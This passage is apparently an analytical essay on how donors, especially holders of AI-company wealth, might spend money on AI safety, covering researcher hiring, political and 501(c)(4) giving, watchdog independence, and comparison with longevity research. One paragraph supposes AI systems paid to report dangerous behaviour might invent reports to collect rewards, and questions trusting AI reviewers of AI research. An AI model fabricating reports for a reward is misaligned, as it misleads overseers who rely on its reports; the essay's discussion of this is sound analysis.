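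The amount for junior researchers depends on how many senior people are hired. The author stops at 200 juniors, or four for each of the 50 senior hires, because there would not be enough managers for more. If only ten senior people joined and each took on four juniors, the amount for juniors would be $400 million and the total would fall from $7 billion to $1.4 billion.

Donors would also need these people to be extraordinarily good. Epoch's latest grant implies a cost of about $300,000 a year per worker, so the $100 million for a senior hire would pay for more than 300 ordinary workers, and the $10 million for a junior hire would pay for 33. A senior researcher who can start an important line of work and supervise others might be worth dozens of average colleagues, but it's harder to believe that one is worth 300. These hires compare better as the field grows. If e is 1 and ordinary spending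 rises from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, the next ordinary dollar does a tenth as much good. The senior hire then has to match only about 33 of the workers the field would have hired at $1 billion, and the junior hire about three.

The value of new hires would also depend on their previous work. Someone who has built powerful models for years may find safety research dull or turn out to be bad at it. Hiring from a company's safety team adds less, since those people were already doing similar work.

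The pay needed to hire these researchers will probably rise and fall with donors' wealth. Much of that wealth is in AI companies' shares, and when those shares rise, so does the pay that non-profits have to beat. Donors with Anthropic shares could become twice as rich and still be able to hire only about the same number of people.

Manifund (2025) makes a related complaint, that funders usually base grants on what a project costs rather than what it is worth. A team that spends $200,000 to achieve something outstanding gets only that $200,000. Paying for results could attract founders who now have better-paid options, and it would use far more money. But someone would have to put a value on each result, which is very difficult when the result is a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe.

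#### Computing power

Spending $100 million a year on computing power would add modestly to the field's budget. According to the list, safety researchers inside AI companies benefit a lot from having plenty of it, while those outside rarely say they are short. The list's explanation is that outsiders haven't imagined what they could do with more.

If so, the larger computing budgets that Coefficient Giving now encourages should lead to bigger experiments. But researchers at companies also have engineers to keep large experiments running, and can work on models that outsiders can't access. Without these advantages, an outside team might struggle to use $10 million of computing well. Large experiments also take more staff time, so this proposal is limited by the same shortage of experienced people as the others.

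#### Paying AI systems to do safety research

AI labour is the only proposal that might absorb tens of billions of dollars and still do a lot of good. Donors would pay to run AI systems that do safety research, especially while AI was rapidly improving itself. The person who estimated the returns thought this could use almost unlimited money, but was very unsure whether donors could spend even $10 billion on it effectively.

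According to the list, AI systems could not yet automate safety research. That kind of judgement goes out of date quickly. Muehlhauser said that by May 2026, many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two.

Somebody still has to check the work. Suppose an experienced researcher can review $1 million worth of research done by AI systems in a year. Spending $10 billion in a year would take 10,000 such researchers, about seven times the number of people Abramovitch counted in the whole field. The money could achieve much more if AI systems reviewed each other's work, but donors would have to trust the reviewers, and much of the research is supposed to find out whether people can trust such systems.

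Donors would also need access to the best models when everyone else wanted them. The companies that own those models might keep most of their computing power for themselves or raise the price steeply. And if a company was going to run the same safety research anyway, a donor's payment would mainly save it money.

A cheaper variant is to pay AI systems for reporting dangerous behaviour, whether their own or another system's. People have run a couple of small experiments, and according to the list, the idea could absorb almost any amount of money. It probably could, since a reward can be as large as the donor likes. But a reward of $1 million is better than one of $1,000 only if the larger sum changes what the system does and someone can tell a true report from one made up to collect the money.

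The spring estimate includes another possible use for unlimited amounts of money. If AI transforms the economy but property rights survive, and wealth can buy control of distant galaxies, altruists could buy some. The writer thought this was currently a worse use of money than AI safety grants, but that it might compete with them if AI safety spending grew a lot.

#### Making people more intelligent

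Human intelligence amplification aims to produce people who are better at solving problems such as alignment, for instance through genetics, drugs or devices connected to the brain. Someone replying to the spring estimate claimed that this work could easily use $100 million, and probably much more if grantmakers actively looked for projects. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post who claimed to be qualified to make grants in the area said that many AI safety leaders rank it second or third, behind stopping AI and trying to solve alignment. The commenter had asked people at Coefficient Giving whether it was worth applying for a job there and had heard nothing back.

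A field that its largest funder has hardly looked at may well contain excellent first projects, so $100 million could achieve a lot. Spending billions usefully would take time and require methods that work and are safe enough for people to use. If the method selects or alters embryos, the first people to benefit will not be ready to do research for about 20 years. That may explain why the field's supporters put stopping AI first, since these children will be too young to help if powerful AI arrives within a few years.

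## Work that stays short of money

PauseAI US organises protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. None of the grantmakers looking for ways to spend billions was funding it. Partly for that reason, Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning each year, planned to give the group $40,000 (*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, 2025).

A group can run short of money in a well-funded field because so much of the funding comes with restrictions. The largest funder may not want to support the group's kind of work, or foundations may be legally unable to. Some groups also have to turn down gifts from the AI industry, where most of the new wealth is.

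### What the largest funder won't pay for

In late 2024, Benjamin Todd estimated that over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. His list of funding gaps included several kinds of work that it had recently stopped supporting:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- problems that would remain even if alignment were solved, such as whether AI systems can have feelings
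- the "rationality community", which includes LessWrong, Lightcone and MIRI
- programmes for high-school students

Staff at what is now Coefficient Giving had confirmed one of these. They had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. The staff also called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

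Todd listed other groups that were getting less money than they could use. These included more than 20 think tanks outside the US that were wary of seeming to be under American influence, and new projects needing less than $250,000, which a large, busy funder could easily miss.

Todd had just helped distribute money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He guessed that groups in the neglected categories had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as the one for other applicants. If so, the last dollar given to them did 1.5 to 3 times as much good as the last dollar given elsewhere in AI safety.

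The gaps were small, though. The fund gave out $19 million, more than it had planned, and then published a list of who would have received another $5 million or $10 million. Even $10 million is about 0.5 per cent of what donors may give in 2026. Gaps of this size give someone with $10,000 or $1 million a useful place to donate, but they wouldn't absorb much of Anthropic's wealth.

Todd expected donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and they have filled some. Technical research was on his list of gaps partly because the main funder had struggled to hire grantmakers for it, and the funder's technical team has since tripled. According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided 74 per cent of the listed funders' giving in 2025 and is forecast to provide 56 per cent in 2026. Some of that money comes from donors other than Good Ventures, and the amount Coefficient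 Giving directed from them more than doubled in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Other funding gaps remained a year later. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) made Lightcone his first choice for donations. He thought it could make excellent use of more than ten times its running costs of about $3 million a year, though he has long-standing ties to it.

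Coefficient Giving disputes part of this account. A member of its AI policy team wrote in late 2024 that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre policy work, even though Good Ventures was unwilling to fund some of it. The team had searched for years and found only a few proposals that met its standards. A critic replied that the team never met most of the people who could do this work, and that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged them from starting.

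Both may be right, because people are unlikely to found an organisation if they have heard that the largest funder won't support it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* also reports a lack of promising applications for most of the work that funders want, including policy advice in neglected countries. A single donation does little to fix this, but a promise of several years' support might help if the right founder hears about it.

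### Two to five times as much good

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it believed outside donors could usually do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' last AI safety grants. It didn't publish a calculation or a list of grants to support the figure.

It did give four reasons for its figure. Good Ventures turns down some outstanding opportunities. Policy groups benefit from donors who suit their politics and location, such as European funders for a European group. A single dominant funder has blind spots, as when Coefficient Giving was slow to expand technical research while a smaller fund was already paying for some of it. Finally, the field has too little money for the size of the risk. This last reason can't support the figure, because it applies equally to the last dollar Good Ventures gives.

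The second reason includes a kind of matching. Many of the best grantees want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept roughly one more dollar from the foundation. This less than doubles the value of a gift, because the foundation's dollar would otherwise have gone to its next-best grant.

Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in that next-best grant and v units at the policy group. The outside gift brings the group two dollars, worth 2v, and takes one from the next-best grant, so the net gain is 2v − 1. If v is 1, the match adds nothing. A matched gift is worth two to five units only if a dollar does 1.5 to 3 times as much good at the group as in the foundation's next-best grant. Todd gives the same range for the neglected groups, but groups that Good Ventures refuses to fund can't get this match.

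The ratio could also rise without outside grants doing any more good. Coefficient Giving expects to spend far more in 2026, and if that makes Good Ventures' last dollar less useful, the same outside grant will look better by comparison. The recommendations are meant for people who give at least $250,000 a year, so smaller donors have to find such opportunities themselves.

### What foundations can't fund

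A 501(c)(3), the kind of US non-profit whose donors get a tax deduction, can do only limited lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates. Private foundations are 501(c)(3)s, so they can't pay for election campaigns. They can give to a 501(c)(4), but only for non-partisan work and only if they follow extra procedures, so they have usually preferred not to.

Most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes don't support 501(c)(4)s either. Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund, so he had to consider political groups separately and use other money for them. Anthropic employees who have already moved shares into such funds will often have to do the same.

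The tax deduction also affects how good a political gift has to be. Under the federal rules for 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3) saves about $341,000 in tax, so the gift really costs about $659,000. A gift to a 501(c)(4) saves nothing, so it has to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Donors whose gifts come to less than 0.5 per cent of their income get no deduction for either. (Gifts of shares work differently. A donor can give shares to a 501(c)(4) without paying the capital gains tax due on a sale, but this doesn't apply to campaign donations.)

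### Checking the lobbying figures

These tax calculations come from an April 2026 forum post that urged donors to stop giving to AI safety research and support 501(c)(4)s instead. The post compared the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). The industry spends far more, but the two numbers are not comparable.

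The $100 million figure appears in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. It covers all lobbying by the top technology companies, not only lobbying on AI. Meta spent $26.29 million, Amazon $17.89 million and Alphabet $13.10 million. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* counts $71 million for eight firms, so the total also depends on which companies are included.

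Nobody seems to have a good figure for AI alone. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. Software and services companies employed 30 per cent of them, and the rest worked for industries such as health care and finance. Some of these lobbyists may have mentioned AI once in a long list of other business.

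The $310,000 figure understates even the Action Fund's lobbying. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* adds $110,000 paid to an outside firm, for a total of $420,000, though the site's own automated check could not verify this. Federal lobbying is also only part of what such a group does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the Action Fund $1.6 million in a single round. By the time the post appeared, the Action Fund was also no longer the largest group of its kind. Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash, according to one of its leaders in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

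OpenAI is a fairer comparison because nearly all its business is AI. It spent almost $3 million on lobbying in 2025, about seven times the Action Fund's $420,000. That gap is still large, but far smaller than the post's ratio of more than 300 to one.

The post also claimed that only three of the 158 grants Coefficient Giving listed for its AI fund in 2025 were for policy work. That count came from a search for the word "policy", and a commenter named five more policy grants of over $1 million each, including one to GovAI, which researches AI governance.

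Dickens's more basic objection was that the important division is between research and advocacy, not between types of non-profit. PauseAI US, MIRI and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, are all 501(c)(3)s that advocate. He thought all except perhaps MIRI were short of money, because most big funders dislike advocacy about the risk of extinction. The author replied that 501(c)(4)s have the bigger problem because so many institutions can't fund them. Dickens accepted that this put them at a disadvantage but doubted that it explained much of the shortage.

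He is probably right about groups like PauseAI US, since any foundation could legally support them but none of the large ones does. His point is stronger for campaigns and heavy lobbying, which foundations can't fund.

### The new political money

In 2025 a former advocate estimated that AI safety donors spent about $20 million a year on direct advocacy, or 2.5 per cent of a total of $800 million. The estimate was very rough, with a range of 1 to 15 per cent, because funders don't publish all their political grants. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in a single gift, as much as the estimated advocacy spending for a whole year.

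The other side has raised more. Technology leaders put over $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. One of them, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation of AI. It had $31.5 million left at the end of June after giving $20 million to allied groups.

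On the same date, the bipartisan Public First PAC, one of three super PACs tied to Public First Action, had about $494,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It had just transferred $3.3 million elsewhere, and most of the network's cash may be in the parent group. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors and declined to do so for Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much more money it could use.

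Donations directly to candidates are easier to assess. The law limits each person to $3,500 per candidate per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so a billionaire can't fill the gap alone. Campaigns also value this money more, because they can spend it on staff and events and control the message. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* traced more than $880,000 in such gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, received $186,000, which would take at least 27 people giving the maximum.

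Direct gifts to candidates are therefore one of the few areas where a donor with $7,000 can contribute something that Moskovitz can't, despite his wealth. The same limits apply to Anthropic's staff, many of whom have already given the maximum, but eligible donors outside the company can still add to a candidate's total.

A donor who advises others in this area has estimated that the best gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, but he gave no public calculation. A candidate may lose, or may win and then turn out to be a poor advocate or make AI safety look partisan. Dickens had not decided whether to support Bores and another candidate, Scott Wiener. He worried that the laws they had sponsored were far too weak to prevent extinction.

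### Watchdogs and critics

METR, which tests AI models, doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice, and that it has turned down donations in order to protect its impartiality.

These rules exclude more of METR's potential funding as the AI industry's share of the field's wealth grows. A gift from someone outside the industry is therefore worth more to METR than to an organisation that can take anyone's money. METR also seems able to use more money, as Scott Alexander suggested. Todd had noted that METR had enough funding in the short term but that its computing budget was growing very fast.

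Other groups have looser rules or none. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer asked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses company money and personal gifts from staff at the leading developers.

Anthropic may soon need outside reviewers more than it does now. Its safety policy, revised in February, calls for independent bodies with no financial interest in the company to review some of its claims. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to do these reviews. A reviewer that gets half its budget from people who own Anthropic shares has a reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody asks it to.

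Donors may also neglect Anthropic's critics. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that three such groups, PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, would receive little of the new money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is unproven, and funders could also have declined because they think that protests don't work or that a halt to AI development isn't feasible.

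Anthropic's staff give money to politicians who want to regulate AI companies, and some have given a lot. But Public First, which Anthropic funds, also supports their two favourite candidates, Bores and Wiener. Such gifts show that employees will give money to support rules their employer can accept, but they are little evidence of whether the same people would fund a campaign to stop Anthropic from building its next model.

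Moderate advocacy for AI safeguards now has a rich backer, so the political groups still short of money are those that want a halt or that attack the leading companies directly. They still depend on people like Dickens and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, ran out of money in 2025. It had argued openly that AI could cause a catastrophe and had drafted a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a licence. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, which accepted the changes they suggested to three draft bills. In an account of the closure, a former employee admitted that nobody really knows how much difference any of this made.

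The former employee blames both the group and its funders. He says the group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders told him that these problems, rather than hostility to advocacy, were the main reason the funding stopped. He had blamed the funders more at first, but partly changed his mind.

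He still thought funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. Funders worry that one group will use up the little time congressional offices have for AI safety, leaving less for better groups, or that it will make the subject partisan. He accepted the second concern but doubted the first, since a staff member who has been to one good event on AI may be more eager to attend another. He also noted that funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, which may make them better at judging papers than at judging lobbying.

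The closure is weak evidence that advocacy in general lacks money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the group more than once, and the group's former employee knew of no funder that had rejected it without at least a brief look. A better-run organisation with the same aims might have survived. But research groups also make bad hires and lose founders, and few close. If funders tolerate these problems in research groups but not in advocacy groups, fewer advocacy groups will last long enough to become good.

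### When a gap is a warning

Funders could reply that much of this work lacks money because it isn't very good. They see far more proposals than an individual donor does, and they talk to referees in private. They also usually don't explain refusals, so a group rejected for quality can sincerely believe, and tell other donors, that it was too bold or too conservative for the funder's taste.

Mowshowitz similarly warns donors that the best opportunities everyone can see have probably been funded already, so those still unfunded include many that others examined and rejected. He thinks funding one of these is a good deal if the donor knows why others haven't, for instance because they have never heard of the project. He therefore recommends that donors give where they have personal knowledge.

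Outsiders can easily check some of the reasons why work in this field stays short of money. Campaign contribution limits are public, and so is METR's refusal of industry money. Neither has anything to do with the quality of the work, so a donor who thinks well of a candidate or of METR can be fairly confident that the funding gap is real. Good Ventures' withdrawal from whole categories, such as digital minds, is also good evidence of a real gap, because it affected strong and weak groups alike.

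It is much harder to tell with PauseAI US. Dickens had concluded from research on protests that peaceful ones probably help, but the best studies covered nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones like those PauseAI US holds. He also thought the campaign for a halt would probably fail, and supported it as the least bad plan he knew. A grantmaker with all the same facts could reasonably turn the group down.

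## The argument for giving to longevity research instead

Dickens looked for the AI safety groups that large funders had missed. Other donors see the same funders and decide to give outside the field. Some choose longevity research, which tries to slow, stop or reverse ageing instead of treating the diseases of old age one at a time.

An early version of this argument appeared in an exchange on an effective altruism forum around 2018. One commenter thought the SENS Research Foundation, an anti-ageing charity, got so little support because anyone who calculated that it beat the best global health charities would also calculate that AI safety beat both. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy was giving more than ever, so fewer effective altruist organisations had room for more funding, and donors could give to a charity like SENS instead.

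*Why SENS makes sense*, a longer appeal on the EA Forum, makes the same move with more care. It puts ageing research second or third among causes, behind reducing existential risk. But it adds that a lower-ranked cause can deserve the money when other donors are already paying for the best work in the top one. (The foundation has since merged with another longevity charity, Lifespan.io, which now runs its laboratory, according to Fight Aging!'s *Fund Research*.)

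Spelled out for AI safety, the argument needs four premises:

1. Another dollar for AI safety would do little good.
2. Another dollar for longevity research would do more.
3. No third use of the money would do better still.
4. The gift would not lead another funder of longevity research to give less.

People mostly argue about premise 1, but a donor doesn't need it. Donors should fund longevity research if it does more good per dollar than AI safety, even if AI safety groups are very short of money. Otherwise they should keep funding AI safety, even after its returns have fallen a long way. A surplus of money in AI safety matters only because it makes premise 2 more likely to be true.

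The forum reply also concluded too quickly that bigger grants leave less room for further funding. Groups such as METR and PauseAI US can stay short of money while others have all they can use, and grants create organisations that will need more money later.

### Other places the money could go

If giving another dollar to AI safety would do very little good, that is a reason to give elsewhere, but not specifically to longevity research. Abramovitch chose animal welfare. A donor who fears that AI could end human history might choose biosecurity, since an engineered pandemic could also end it. Another donor might save the money for later.

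Dickens made this kind of comparison in *Where I am donating in 2024* for work on the long-term future of animals. He was 99 per cent confident that this work was far more neglected than reducing existential risk to humans. He still thought it 65 per cent likely that money for existential risk did more good at the funding levels of the time, partly because he expected a future with friendly AI to be good for animals too. Neglect alone didn't persuade him to favour the animal work, but he wasn't very confident, and AI safety has received a lot more money since.

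The most recent detailed case for longevity research, *Why effective altruists ought to consider donating to hasten* (2026), compares it with malaria nets. The article starts from an estimate that ageing kills about 100,000 people a day, or slightly more than one a second. Malaria nets prevent a death for about $5,500. So if a gift of $5,500 brings the end of ageing forward by one second, it saves as many lives as the same amount spent on nets.

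The article assumes that $173.4 billion would bring the end of ageing forward by a year, and infers that $5,500 would bring it forward by a second. The inference is reasonable, since early money usually achieves more than later money. But nobody has shown that the assumption is true, and someone who doubts it has no reason to accept the one-second estimate.

Even if the article is right about malaria nets, it doesn't compare longevity research with AI safety. Its conclusion is that people ought to give to ageing research if they aren't giving to other worthy causes, so it doesn't apply to donors who already give to AI safety.

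Aubrey de Grey, the foundation's former chief science officer, gave some reasons to doubt that another funder would have paid for its work. In *Interview with Aubrey de Grey, chief science officer of the SENS Research Foundation*, he says that the part of the US government that funds the biology of ageing mostly supports research driven by curiosity, while SENS had a practical goal, and that the government's programmes for high-risk medical research are tiny. These are plausible reasons to think governments were unlikely to have paid instead, though he was running a charity that needed donations. They don't apply to billionaires, several of whom have funded longevity research directly. As in AI safety, a donor would need to find work that the billionaires are missing.

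Displacement can also strengthen the case for switching. In the earlier example, a gift to AI safety was worth only about 68 per cent of its apparent value because a large funder might have paid anyway. A longevity gift that displaced nothing would only have to do more good than that 68 per cent.

### The break-even point

As before, set the value of AI safety's next dollar at 1 when the field spends $1 billion a year. If that value is inversely proportional to the field's spending, and longevity research's next dollar is worth 0.1 on the same scale, donors should switch to longevity research when AI safety spending reaches $10 billion a year.

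The table repeats this calculation for other values. The middle column of sums uses the proportional fall, and the columns on either side use the slower fall (e = 0.5) and the steeper fall (e = 1.5) from the section on returns.

| Value of longevity's next dollar | Switch if returns fall slowly | If they fall in proportion | If they fall steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | $4B a year | $2B a year | $1.6B a year |
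| One tenth | $100B | $10B | $4.6B |
| One hundredth | $10,000B | $100B | $22B |

With a value of one half and a proportional fall, the time to switch is near, since donors are likely to give $1.8 billion this year. With a value of one tenth, it would come in 2030 if spending kept growing by 60% a year. With a value of one hundredth, it would probably never come, because even $100 billion of new money would run out before spending reached $100 billion a year.

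These figures assume that the returns to longevity research never fall. That hardly matters for someone with $10,000 to give, but it matters a great deal for Anthropic's founders. Suppose the kind of longevity research a donor favours gets $100 million a year, its next dollar is worth a tenth, and its returns also fall in proportion. Once donors double its budget to $200 million, the next dollar is worth only a twentieth, and AI safety is again the better choice until its own spending reaches $20 billion. On these assumptions, the best split gives longevity research $1 for every $100 that goes to AI safety, or about 1 per cent of the money.

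The right value is much harder to determine, and could be a half, a hundredth or something else. Suppose, for illustration, that AI safety spends $1 billion a year, and that at this level of spending, extra money reduces the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion. Nobody has measured this rate, and the true one could be ten times higher or lower. With 8.2 billion people alive, another $1 billion at the assumed rate would save 8.2 million lives on average.

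At $5,500 a life, $1 billion of longevity research would save about 180,000 people, a forty-fifth as many as the same money would save through AI safety. But *Why SENS makes sense* calculates a cost of $2.50 a life from de Grey's claim that $1 billion would bring the defeat of ageing forward by about ten years. At that cost, $1 billion would save 400 million people, nearly 50 times as many as AI safety. If de Grey were right, and AI safety's returns fell in proportion as its funding rose, donors should have stopped increasing that funding when it reached about $20 million a year.

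Both prices come from people who want more money for ageing research, and they differ by a factor of 2,200. With a gap that large, it hardly matters to the comparison whether AI safety spends $1 billion or $2 billion. The increase in Coefficient Giving's budget is therefore a weak reason for a donor to switch to longevity research.

### Whose lives count

The comparison so far has counted lives, but counting years of life instead can give a very different answer. People saved by AI safety work might have 40 years left on average, whereas *Why SENS makes sense* credits each person saved from ageing with 1,000 years. Even at $5,500 a life, $1 billion of longevity research would then provide about 180 million years of life, against 330 million from AI safety. That raises its value from a forty-fifth of AI safety's to more than half. But if ageing will be curable within those 40 years, many of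 the people saved from AI would also live for 1,000 years, and most of what longevity research gains from counting years would disappear.

Counting future people strengthens the case for AI safety over longevity research. Human extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Bringing a cure for ageing forward by a year mainly helps the people who would have died in that year, since those born later get the cure in either case. If a donor counts ten future people for each person now alive, preventing extinction becomes eleven times as valuable, while the value of an earlier cure hardly changes.

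Some supporters of longevity research reject that way of counting. Raiany Romanni, a bioethicist at the Amaranth Foundation, which supports work on extending human lifespan, wrote in 2024 that she values human life above everything else. She argues that creating more people is no substitute for keeping existing people alive, because each person is irreplaceable. She also puts human lives ahead of animal lives for now, though she doesn't eat animals and hopes they will one day have equal rights.

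One reader who shares her interest in longevity replied that human life is worth protecting because it is full of good experiences. On that view, improving the lives of existing humans or animals also does good. Longevity research partly fits this view, because the years it would add are meant to be healthy.

A comment beneath *Why SENS makes sense*, passing on a remark from Reddit, suggests why so few effective altruists put ageing first. Supporters have to be unconventional enough to see ageing as a problem that medicine should solve, but conventional enough to care mainly about humans who are alive today. Most people who depart from common opinion on one of these questions also depart from it on another:

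| What a donor cares about most | Likely first choice |
|---|---|
| Future people | Preventing existential catastrophes |
| Animals | Farmed or wild animal welfare |
| People alive now, with ageing taken as natural | Global health |
| People alive now, with ageing seen as curable | Longevity research |

This is a rough sketch of how people tend to think, and plenty of donors fit in more than one row. Dickens, for example, cares about the far future, but he has also written that AI is his most likely cause of death and that he would rather not die. The sketch still helps show who should find the redirection argument persuasive. Longevity research is quite possibly an obvious second choice for someone who supports AI safety mainly because AI might kill them and their family, since ageing is the other thing likely to kill them. It isn't an obvious second choice for someone who supports AI safety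 for the sake of future generations.

### If powerful AI comes first

A gift to longevity research takes a long time to help anyone. If very capable AI arrives in the meantime and kills everyone, the research will have achieved nothing. If the AI is safe and good at medicine, it may find a cure so quickly that the earlier research saves little time. The gift therefore does most of its good in futures where powerful AI comes late or helps less with ageing than people expect.

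Suppose the longevity research a donor funds today would lead to treatments in 20 years, and the donor sees a 70 per cent chance that powerful AI will have made it irrelevant by then. The gift keeps only 30 per cent of its expected value. If the next dollar for longevity research was worth a tenth as much as the next dollar for AI safety before this adjustment, it is now worth 3 per cent as much. With proportional returns, donors would switch to longevity research when AI safety spending reached $33 billion a year instead of $10 billion.

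A donor who expects powerful AI in 50 years would make a much smaller deduction. They might also see less need to fund AI safety now, because researchers would have decades to do the work and better models to study. Longevity research therefore looks best to people who think AI is dangerous but far off. The short timelines that Muehlhauser reported among employees of leading AI companies weaken the case for it.

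One objection is that even very clever AI may be slow to cure ageing. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text, but no comparable collection of data exists on how human bodies age, and a drug trial can take years no matter who designed the drug. If so, experiments on ageing done now could still be valuable later because they would supply some of the missing data. Others expect advanced AI to overcome these limits by running huge numbers of experiments on cells and short-lived animals. Nobody can test either prediction yet, and a donor who gives to longevity research is partly betting that AI will be slow to cure ageing.

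### Longer lives and the rush to build AI

Another argument is that longevity research would reduce the risk from AI. Some people want AI quickly because they hope it will cure ageing before they die. If they expected a cure without AI, they might be willing to wait until AI was safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) sets out the logic behind their impatience. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

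Bostrom doesn't present 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. His fuller models allow for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, and for people who would rather not gamble the life they have. In many of these models, the best course is to reach the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause for months or a few years before using it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

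In the simple model, longevity research would have to add centuries to people's lives to lower the threshold of acceptable risk by much. A drug that added ten years, so that people had 50 left instead of 40, would be a triumph by any normal medical standard, but it would lower the threshold only from 97 to 96 per cent. The threshold would be 90 per cent if people had 140 years left, and 50 per cent if they had 700. If they had 1,400 years left without superintelligence, they would gain no extra life by taking any risk at all.

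People might start to expect longer lives before death rates fall. Bostrom imagines them becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would still expect to be alive. Yet when he models a sudden drop in death rates to the level he expects after superintelligence, the best pause gets longer, "but not dramatically so". This is partly because he assumes that most safety progress comes early in the pause, and partly because he discounts future years by 3 per cent a year. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, some of the pauses become much longer. One critic on the forum LessWrong complained that he never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although so much depends on it.

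David Wood, who runs the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation part-time, argues in *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026) that hopelessness about ageing makes people more willing to gamble on AI, and that a clear success in the laboratory would make them less so. To try for such a success, his foundation plans to give eight treatments to ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would normally live to about 30 months, and hopes at least to double the time they have left. This would be like 50-year-olds who expect to reach 80 living to 110. In an earlier experiment, the effects of four treatments added up but fell short of that target.

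Wood is asking for donations to his own charity, but he doesn't want them to come out of funding for AI safety. He calls longevity research "a complement (not a replacement)" for work on alignment and regulation. He gives donors a second reason to support longevity research, but he doesn't claim that AI safety has too much money.

The weakest part of the argument is its psychological claim that fear of ageing makes people hurry to build AI. *Alex P's Shortform* reports that people in longevity circles very commonly expect AI to cure ageing and dismiss concerns about its safety. That is useful first-hand evidence about longevity enthusiasts, but they aren't the people building AI. Wood accepts that profit, prestige and competition between countries also drive the race, and he has no estimate of how much of the hurry comes from fear of ageing. A survey of AI researchers would be a cheap way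 to start finding out, and a donor might want to fund one before funding mouse experiments.

Timing is also a problem. Wood thinks the decisive mouse result will more likely come from a later experiment, completed by the end of 2030. In his illustrative forecast, treatments would make healthy older people biologically at least five years younger by 2035 and ten years younger by 2040. If powerful AI arrives before 2030, these results will come too late to influence how people build it.

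Success in longevity research could even increase the risk from AI, because longer working lives would keep experienced AI developers in their jobs, along with safety researchers. Campaigning for longevity could also backfire before any cure exists, since people who come to believe that ageing is curable, but not in time for them, have more reason to want AI developed quickly. On the other hand, politicians and executives who expected to live for centuries would have more to lose from a catastrophe. Some advocates also think a pause in AI development would win more support if it exempted medical research. Nobody has shown which of these effects would be largest.

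### Spending the AI industry's money on ageing

A different proposal is to redirect the money that companies spend on building AI. One forum writer estimates that the industry spends around $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research gets far less than $10 billion. He argues that spending the $200 billion on biology instead would probably solve ageing sooner, with virtually no risk of extinction.

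A critic replied that people aren't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand, and that AI would be the better investment for someone who cared only about ageing. Falling returns support the first point. If each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of progress, 20 times as much money adds only a little over four times as much progress as one doubling. That could still be a great deal, and funding longevity research instead would avoid a risk that AI research creates, so the proposal may well be right about what society should do.

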